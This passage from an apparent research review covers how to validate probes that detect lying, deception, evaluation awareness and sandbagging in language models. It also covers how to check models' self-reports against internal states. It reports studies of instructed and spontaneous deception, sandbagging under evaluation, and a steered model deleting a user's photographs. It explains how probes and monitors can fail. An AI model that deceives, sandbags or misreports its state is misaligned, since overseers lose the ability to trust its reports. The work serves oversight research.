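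To test a lie probe, the researcher can copy an activation from a run in which the reply obeys into a run in which the same reply disobeys, and then record the probe's score. The patch should be at an earlier layer than the probe, so that the result also depends on how the model processes the change. At the probe's own layer, adding a vector *d* changes the score by exactly *w* · *d*, which the researcher can calculate without running the model.

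*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models represent the expertise of the person they are talking to, measures the effect of a patch as

*E* = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Here "source" is the probe's score in the run that supplies the activation, and "target" is its score in the run that receives it. If an obedient lie (the source) scores 3, a disobedient lie (the target) scores −1, and the patched run scores 2, then *E* = 3/4, so the patched activation carries three quarters of the effect of obedience on the score. The fraction becomes unstable when the source and target scores are nearly equal, so the study excluded the cases where they differed by less than 0.05, which were about a fifth of all cases.

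Patching needs several controls. Copying an activation back into the run it came from should change nothing, and patching at the probe's own layer should give an *E* near 1. The most important control is adding a vector of the same length in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance might move the score. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real difference with 32 such random vectors. Researchers who intervene on whole components instead of directions need a similarly matched control. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, with random heads whose output weights have the same norm.

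An intervention can have a larger effect than the random control and still have a very small one. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) swapped the activations of selected neurons between human-written and GPT-4-written texts. In one direction, the swap changed the probe's classification 1.23% of the time, which was 16 times as often as swapping random neurons did.

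### Checking what the intervention changed

A change in the score is evidence of confounding only if the intervention left the target alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) grades an intervention by its completeness, meaning how fully it changes the intended property, and its selectivity, meaning how little it changes another. Both come from separate validation probes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines selectivity as

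selectivity = 1 − (change in the validation probe's output) / (largest possible change)

Suppose the researcher tries to change obedience alone, and a validation probe's probability that the reply is a lie rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The largest possible change was from 0.6 to 0, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, so the two scores are combined in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For lie probes, the validation probes must be trained on a crossed dataset, or they may have the same confounder as the probe under test.

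Selectivity matters because a steering vector for the confounder may contain the target. Suppose a researcher computes an obedience vector as the average obedient activation minus the average disobedient one, using the data with 75% agreement. Lies are more common among the obedient replies, so the difference is *u* + 2*v*, whereas changing only obedience would add 2*v*. Adding this vector raises the score of a perfect lie probe by 1, half as much as changing an honest reply to a lie would. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the probe responds to obedience. With 100% agreement, the vector is 2*u* + 2*v*, and it raises the perfect probe's score by 2, as much as changing an honest reply to a lie would.

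Building the vector from pairs that differ only in obedience solves this in the two-label model, but may not be enough in a real one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that if a model's directions for two properties aren't perpendicular, changing one property also changes the other. Its example is that steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. A vector may also depend on how the researcher worded the pairs. Noël found this for evaluation awareness and mentions that researchers build directions for refusal and truthfulness the same way, so it makes sense to repeat the test with vectors built from several wordings.

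Patching avoids the need to estimate a vector, but it copies everything stored at that position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the method's main risks, along with the chance of creating an activation the model would never produce by itself. If a patch copies both obedience and role-play, its effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Changing the probe's direction and measuring behaviour

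For the second question, researchers steer or ablate along the probe's own direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction and shows whether more of it changes the output. Ablation removes the direction. If *ŵ* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

With *ŵ* = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Steering a model along a lie probe's direction may make it lie more. If the prompt orders the model to lie, this is only weak evidence that the probe detects lying, because making the model more obedient would also produce more lies. A better design repeats the steering with prompts that order the model to tell the truth. Steering towards lying should increase lies under both kinds of prompt, while steering towards obedience should increase them only when the prompt orders the model to lie.

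In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction *t*_G in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had the model judge factual statements as "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

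They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the angle between each feature and the probe's direction. The other used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, although chance would give about two. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and measured how often the model's answer changed and how far the probe's score moved relative to its original size:

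| Features removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more than twice as much of the activation, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why they changed fewer answers. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changed answers weren't garbled output. The contrast was weaker on statements that the researchers had kept out of the rankings, where shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and features that ranked high only for the probe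 changed 8.5%.

The results are less damaging to the probe than the title suggests. Ablating the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour. The features in the first row were also chosen using the probe, with each feature's usual strength taken into account. But a feature's angle to the probe alone does not show whether the feature matters.

It is also unclear what role these features play in deception. In a count of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model became slightly less accurate. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the features control the answer, not that removing them restores honesty. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change from "True" to "False" than the reverse.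 Removing the features changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Removing a direction that affects how readily the model says "True" would give a similar result whether or not the model was using that direction to deceive.

### What an ablation leaves behind

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that ablation usually doesn't remove the information it targets. Researchers often take a small effect from ablation as evidence that the model doesn't need the information, but this assumes the ablation removed it.

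Suppose a model stores a label *y* twice, so that the activation is (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can recover the label perfectly from the second number. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first number, even though the label is still present, and stays the same if they use the second, even though the model needs the label. Neither result shows whether the model could work without *y*.

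Jiang tested this on small networks that had learned to track a property of a sequence as they processed it, such as whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity) or how deeply brackets were nested. After ablating a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. Its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs.

The alternative is to keep going. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on what is left, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Removing all these directions from the running model is a much better test of whether it needs the information. Jiang reports the result as a relative drop:

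drop = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance)

On parity and a task about combining permutations, ablating one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set of directions reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The near-zero effects of single ablations were therefore misleading in most of these networks. In one exceptional run, removing 23 directions was enough to bring a new probe down to chance, but the network still solved the task.

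The random comparison is essential because removing many directions is damaging in itself. On the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in networks only 128 dimensions wide. Removing 100 random directions from the transformer reduced its performance by 59%, so Jiang also compared the results at 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced performance by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%. In the larger pretrained models, the procedure often reached its limit before the probes fell to chance. It also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a non-linear copy of the information could remain.

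If obedience is correlated with lying in a lie probe's data, the procedure will keep removing directions until it has removed obedience too, and any change in behaviour could come from losing obedience. The researcher therefore needs a dataset in which lying and obedience are uncorrelated before starting to remove directions. Confounding is a smaller problem in Jiang's tasks, because a program computes their labels exactly.

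### Accurate probes with no effect on the output

The way a researcher fits a probe can also decide whether its direction has any effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If one expresses the activations in directions that don't correlate with each other, the weight on each direction is

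weight = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* sets the penalty, which is 0 in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. With *λ*/*n* = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01.

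Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B. They took a prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s and replaced the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the value from a person born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its prediction of the decade should move towards the 1980s. They also trained a direction specifically to have this effect, with a method called distributed alignment search:

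| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error in the decade after the swap | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors are mean squared errors on two scales. The ordinary probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along its direction did not reduce the error compared with no intervention. The ridge probe predicted less well, but swapping along its direction roughly halved the error.

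Part of the ordinary probe's advantage came from overfitting. Its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out people, while the ridge probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer that tracks a three-state random process, the ordinary probe predicted better than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, and its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

This favours penalising large weights, but the study covers one language model and only probes that predict continuous quantities, whereas most lie probes are logistic. Emneby and colleagues also recommend choosing the penalty that gives the most faithful response to an intervention. That recommendation needs more care with a lie probe, because the direction with the best effect on an instructed lie could be the one that most strongly represents obedience.

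### Detecting and controlling

A probe that detects lies well isn't necessarily good for controlling them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a range of directions between LDA and difference in means in three models, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction disturbs neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

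The two-label model helps explain this result. LDA is the better detector, but moving an honest reply to where the lies usually are requires adding the difference in means. That vector also contains four times as much obedience, relative to lying, as the LDA direction. Steering with a good detector may therefore fail, and steering with the difference in means may succeed because it also changes obedience.

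The best token position for probing can also differ from the best one for steering. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios that either instructed it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. Probes for uninstructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.981 on the response tokens but only 0.604 on the last token of the prompt. Yet directions computed at that token worked best for steering.

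Luikham had another model rate each response for fabrication from 0 to 100. Without an instruction to deceive, the average was 6.2. Adding a direction from uninstructed deception raised it to 45.9, and adding one from instructed deception raised it to 84.8. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations, which gives a stronger direction. But the system prompt determined the labels for the instructed data, so this direction may also represent obedience to the instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate obedience from deception.

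In scenarios where the model had fabricated something without being told to, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the responses honest, and subtracting the uninstructed one made 86% honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average. Without this comparison, a researcher who saw 35% for a deception direction might have taken it as evidence that the direction controlled deception. The main effects are well above 35%, but they come from few scenarios, and the percentages would fit 28 and 25 out of 29.

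Steering can also fail because the researcher chose an unsuitable layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well each of 24 kinds of concept aligned with the model's output at each layer. In three models, this measure correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.90. A probe may therefore detect a concept at a layer where adding the concept's direction has little effect on the next word.

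A model sometimes represents a property that has little to do with its next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and continues with a neutral word such as "removed". A good toxicity probe should still respond to the quotation. The researchers traced which features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time but moved the probe's score by only 0.7.

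The researchers selected each set of features for its effect on one measure, so it is unsurprising that removing the set changed that measure. The more useful finding is that each removal had little effect on the other measure. This separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal hardly affected the truthfulness score. The features used for detection and output may overlap more for truthfulness than for toxicity, but in both cases a probe can be accurate without its features controlling what the model says next.

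### A worked case: evaluation awareness and sandbagging

In a forum report from June 2026, an independent researcher examined both questions for one direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, aiming to find out whether evaluation awareness causes the model to sandbag. The researcher calls the results preliminary, but the controls make the report a useful example.

The author built the direction from a dataset that crossed context with format, as Devbunova's did. In this dataset, each question appeared in all four cells, and only a short phrase distinguished the test from ordinary use. At layer 24, the difference in means separated the two contexts on held-out questions with an AUROC of about 0.99. With new phrases in matched formats, the AUROC fell to about 0.81. Random directions, prompt length and features of the format gave a baseline of about 0.64, so the direction probably reflects more than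 format.

The result depended heavily on the layer. With the new phrases, the AUROC was 0.910 at layer 8, 0.898 at layer 12 and 0.865 at layer 14, but at layer 24 it was 0.635, no better than the baseline. The probe at the layer with the near-perfect score had mostly learned the particular phrases used in training. The author had fixed a rule for choosing the layer before seeing any steering results, and it selected layer 12.

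For the second question, the author gave the model 300 multiple-choice questions and steered it with nine strengths from −2 to +2. To count as a cause of sandbagging, the direction had to change accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, with the expected sign, and by more than a control set of 24 random directions did. At layer 12, accuracy changed by only 1.77 points between the extreme strengths, which was not distinguishable from the random directions (*p* = 0.20). At layer 24, it changed by 11.3 points, which could have been mistaken for a real effect without the control, but the change had the wrong sign and was no larger than with random directions.

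The author concludes that the direction detects the framing of the test but doesn't cause sandbagging at these strengths. However, the steering was very gentle. It changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of about 0.001, whereas removing 16 shared features in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment gave 0.11. The two figures come from different models and texts, but a difference of about a hundredfold suggests that stronger steering was possible, and the author plans to try it. Steering too strongly can also cause problems. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B for evaluation awareness, it returned empty responses at some settings.

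There is also a reason to expect steering to have no effect at any strength. The model sandbagged because it was following an instruction in its prompt, so it didn't need to work out whether it was being tested. Evaluation awareness could still cause sandbagging in a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test. Testing this would require steering a model organism trained to behave that way.

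The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag, with an AUROC of 0.542 at layer 24. But the labels for this test were doubtful. The author identified sandbagged questions by comparing the model's answers under an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt, and separately by adding small random changes to the model's weights to see whether its accuracy recovered. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions (about 54%), so even a good detector of sandbagging could score close to chance.

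## Comparing a model's report about itself with a probe of its state

Suppose a model is being tested and denies it. The denial alone can't show whether the model represents its situation as a test. A misreport is a model's false statement about its own state, so identifying one requires measuring that state separately. Researchers usually do this with a probe, and any confounder of the probe can make an accurate report look false.

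There are four combinations of probe result and report:

| | The model says it has the state | The model says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe score high** | Accurate report, or something else drives both | Misreport, guess or false alarm |
| **Probe score low** | Missed by the probe, or the model claims a state it lacks | Accurate denial, or both are wrong |

A model's report and a probe of its state can disagree for at least three reasons. The probe may be wrong. The model may have no definite state and answer with a confident guess, which is an error but doesn't contradict any internal state. Or the model may have the state and deny it, which is a misreport but not necessarily a lie, because the model may be unable to put the state into words.

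An invented example shows how common the first explanation can be. Of 1,000 conversations, 100 have the state, and the probe flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. If the model always reports accurately, the probe still flags the state in 90 conversations where the model denies it, and all 90 are false alarms. If the model instead denies the state in half of the 100 conversations that have it, the probe flags 45 of those 50. Together with the 90 false alarms, that makes 135 flagged denials, of which only a third are misreports.

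### Agreement from a shared cause

Agreement between the model's report and the probe is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model discussing a funeral may rate its sadness at 8 out of 10 while a sadness probe also gives a high score, but both could be responding to the topic rather than to sadness.

A model's report about its internal state can depend on something correlated with that state instead of the state itself. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this problem "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron. If a neuron responds to legal vocabulary, a model can estimate the neuron's activation from the text without using the neuron.

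They tested for this by replacing the neuron's value while the model ran. A report that depends on the neuron should follow the new value. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated highly with natural values. But for neurons in late layers, at tokens before the last, the reports followed replaced values no better than chance. Including replaced values in the training mostly fixed this. If a model instead reported replaced values accurately but not natural ones, that would suggest it detects tampering but can't report its normal state.

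### The 2023 taxonomy of disagreements

This kind of analysis goes back to *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had found that probes sometimes judge facts more accurately than a model's own answers do, and some concluded that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues compared probes with the models' answers on GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), using three sets of questions and factual claims.

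For each question, they recorded the probability that the model's answer gave to the correct option and the probability that a linear probe gave to it. Dividing each scale into thirds produces nine cases:

| Probe's probability for the correct option | Answer's probability below ⅓ | Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Above ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ⅔ | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
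| Below ⅓ | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

Confabulation means that one of the two is confidently wrong while the other is unsure. Heterogeneity means that one is confidently right while the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions. Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" from earlier work but didn't claim that the models intended to deceive.

In most disagreements between a model's answer and the probe, one of the two was uncertain. CREAK, a set of true and false claims, was the only dataset where models often confidently contradicted a correct probe, and the probe also made many errors there. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, against 71.0% for the probe. Liu and colleagues used a single question format and thought a better one might change the pattern, so some of the apparent deception may come from a badly phrased question.

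On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The model's answers must have contained correct information that the probe lacked, which doesn't fit the idea that the model was withholding the truth and the probe had found it. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets.

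The proportions apply to two old models and can't be carried over to current ones. The models also answered questions about the world, not about themselves. Checking how confident the probe and the model's answer each are before interpreting a disagreement is still useful.

### Ratings of mood and the effect of asking

When a model rates its own states, the question itself creates a further difficulty. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After each reply, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was.

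They built a probe for each of the four states from replies in which the model had followed an instruction to be, for example, sad or happy. They then compared the ratings with probe scores taken at different points. The figures are standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score, averaged over the models:

| Where the probe score comes from | Association with the rating, range over the four states |
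|---|---|
| The reply before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| The start of the next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| The start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The ratings thus mainly follow the model's activations after the question is asked. The question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply, which mentions no feeling, shifted it just as much. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking disturbs the state. The probe may instead be responding to the request for a number, with the model's mood unchanged. In either case, a score taken after the question is a poor measure of the state before it.

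Steering along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, with an average change of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. This suggests the models use these directions to produce ratings. However, in the two models where the researchers also steered along 20 random directions, only four of the eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

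The specificity test checks whether, for example, a happiness rating follows the happiness probe more closely than the other three probes. With scores taken after the question, the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when about 8 would be expected if the four probes were interchangeable. Compared with shuffled probes, ratings were associated with their own probe somewhat more than chance would predict. But in Llama 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the happiness probe.

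The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of the user almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant". Neither the ratings' link to the earlier probe score nor their specificity to one state improved with model size, though the results may not hold for much larger models.

The probes were built from replies written under instructions to express a mood, and one of the two validation tests used such instructions again. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may therefore track the mood a reply expresses rather than the model's own state. If the model's happiness rating doesn't specifically follow the happiness probe, a low probe score alongside a rating of 7 is not enough to show that the model misreported its state.

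### What the input alone predicts

A report can also be accurate without any access to internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is. Another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text. The correct report therefore doesn't show privileged access, which means that a report depends on internal information that an outside observer of the text doesn't have.

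In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether a model needs access to its internal state to produce the results earlier taken as evidence of introspection. In one type of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a feature of the model's activations, show the model some sentences with their group labels, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on layer 0, the word vectors that enter the model before it has processed any context. Given as many labeled examples as the model, the classifier matched or beat the model's predictions.

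A second experiment concerned conflicts between what a model has learned and a false claim in its prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Earlier researchers had measured the strength of the learned and the contradicting answer inside the model, divided each measurement into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the layer-0 vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These are the percentages of correct predictions:

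| What made the prediction | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier given true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The comparison shows that the names alone are enough to reach the models' level of accuracy. It doesn't show that the classifiers learn better, because they had up to 450 training examples and the models had only 30. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may detect how common each name is.

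They also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, which removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, and asked the model to predict that probe's output. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. This is weaker evidence, because a model with access to its activations might still fail to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples.

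### An injected state that models rarely report

Researchers can create a known internal state by adding a vector to a model's activations. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a "pain" direction that other researchers had derived by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara added it to two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models what had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing as the options.

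Three controls show what a correct answer would mean:

- **Sham runs** add no vector, which gives the rate of false reports.
- **Matched random directions** change the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction does, so a model can't tell them apart by the amount of disruption.
- **Text-only runs** show the model its own altered answer without the vector, which reveals what it can infer from its words.

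In 35 of 36 combinations of model version, wording and dose, the 7B and 8B models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of 120 when it had only its text to use. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 steered trials.

Ferrara also kept the vector active while the models answered. At about the original researchers' dose, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of trials, but it also attributed pain to a neutral passage by someone else in 38.3%. Only one of the five model versions named pain significantly more often for itself than for the passage, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

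Yet the vector was easy to detect and affected behaviour. A probe at the last token before the report separated pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, against 58 to 77% in text-only runs. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs 0% of the time in sham runs, 80% under the pain direction, 29% under sadness and 23% under a random direction.

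The answer "nothing changed" was false, but this doesn't show that the models were hiding pain, because the direction may not represent pain. In a check on Llama, the direction made the model write words like "guilty" and "worthless", never words for physical pain. None of the options described self-criticism, but a model could still have answered that something had changed. Without its adapter, Qwen2.5-32B answered "nothing changed" in all 17,640 reports.

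A successful probe doesn't show that the model can report the state. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. After the model had been trained a little, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers stayed at chance. In the released model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

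The model's accuracy also depended on the layer where the vector was injected. It was 89.6% at layer 0 but 37.7% at layer 6, so failure at one layer doesn't prove that the model is generally unable to report. Ferrara tried two other layers in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, and neither model's choices moved significantly towards pain.

Ferrara then trained small additions to the models to report the injected state. The trained models were correct on every held-out task. But when trained on some directions and tested on others, they named the new directions at most 6% of the time with the wording used in training, and they often reported sadness as pain. The activations therefore contained enough information for a correct report, but the training may have created the ability to use it.

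A researcher who records only a model's answer can also miss a signal in its stated confidence. In Ferrara's earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, so its answers had an AUROC of 0.500. But its stated confidence tended to be lower when there had been an intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647.

### Evidence that some reports depend on internal states

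The strongest positive evidence comes from a task whose answer can't be inferred from the text. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ten words. They either added a concept vector to the activation at one word or made no change, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was identical with and without the vector, so a classifier given only the text could do no better than chance.

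On average across six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3-4B identified the correct position in 54% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, respectively. With one labelling, though, Llama reported an injection in 87% of these trials.

Zou and colleagues judge the results by four criteria taken from earlier work by Jack Lindsey:

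- **Accuracy:** the report describes the state correctly. The researchers know where they put the vector, so they can check this directly.
- **Grounding:** changing the state changes the report. Moving the vector changed which position the models named.
- **Internality:** the model doesn't infer the state from text it has already written. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer.
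- **Metacognitive representation:** the report comes from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

For the last criterion, they traced the report to two groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports an injection, and "router" heads help select the position. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position. When they gave the two groups outputs from injections at different positions, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5%.

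This is good evidence for grounding, but the researchers call their support for the last criterion indirect. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state, but the rule wouldn't need to represent the state as its own.

Zou and colleagues argue that the models don't rely on a general anomaly detector, because the models located random vectors of the same size in at most 7% of trials. Part of the difference between concepts and random vectors comes from selection, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best and didn't select the random vectors this way. Half of the vectors in Rubin and colleagues' experiment were random, so the model must have located at least 79% of them to reach its overall accuracy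 of 89.6%. That model had to name a sentence and couldn't answer "none", which may explain some of the difference between the two experiments.

These findings are compatible with Ferrara's, because a model may be able to locate a change without being able to identify it. Zou and colleagues asked where a change had occurred, while Ferrara asked what the change was.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) offer another way to test grounding. They fine-tuned models to make decisions based on hidden preferences, and some models then described these preferences accurately without training in self-report. In the accurate models, the components that influenced the decision overlapped more with those that influenced the report than in the other models. In this restricted setting, researchers could therefore find signs of a faithful report without interpreting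 its content.

### Checks before an accusation of misreporting

Suppose an evaluation-awareness probe gives a high score, but the model, when asked whether it is being tested, says it is talking to an ordinary user. An auditor who suspects a misreport should start with the probe score from before the question. The auditor can then ask the question in one copy of the conversation and a neutral question, such as how long the last reply was, in another. If the score rises only after the question about testing, that question may have caused the rise. A probe that uses the answer to a follow-up such as "Did you lie?" needs the same comparison.

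The auditor should also measure several states, such as evaluation awareness, role-play, uncertainty and suspicion of the user. A probe and a question for each of these four states give 16 pairs of probe and report. Each report should correlate more strongly with the probe for the same state than with the other three probes. If the model's answers about being tested correlate mainly with the uncertainty probe, a denial that it is being tested is weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Asking the model whether the user thinks the conversation is a test would show whether its answers are specific to its own state.

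The auditor can next run an input-only baseline, giving the transcript to a text classifier and to another model and using each to predict both the probe score and the first model's answer. If these baselines predict the score well, the probe may be tracking how artificial the transcript looks. If they predict the answer as well as the probe does, there is no evidence that the answer depends on anything internal to the first model.

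The auditor can also inject the evaluation-awareness direction into runs with identical text and see whether the report changes, using sham runs and matched random directions for comparison. Another control changes the prompt but not the activations. Singh and colleagues told models "You are obsessed with X" and asked whether anyone had injected a thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection, although there was none. Even when the models had a separate option for reporting manipulation through the text, they couldn't reliably tell it apart from an injection.

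If no injection changes the model's answer, its "no" is little evidence about its state, and the auditor has no basis for claiming that it is hiding something. If the answer does change with the injected direction, the auditor still needs to test natural cases where the state is known, because a model that reports an artificial disturbance may be unable to report a state that arises without one.
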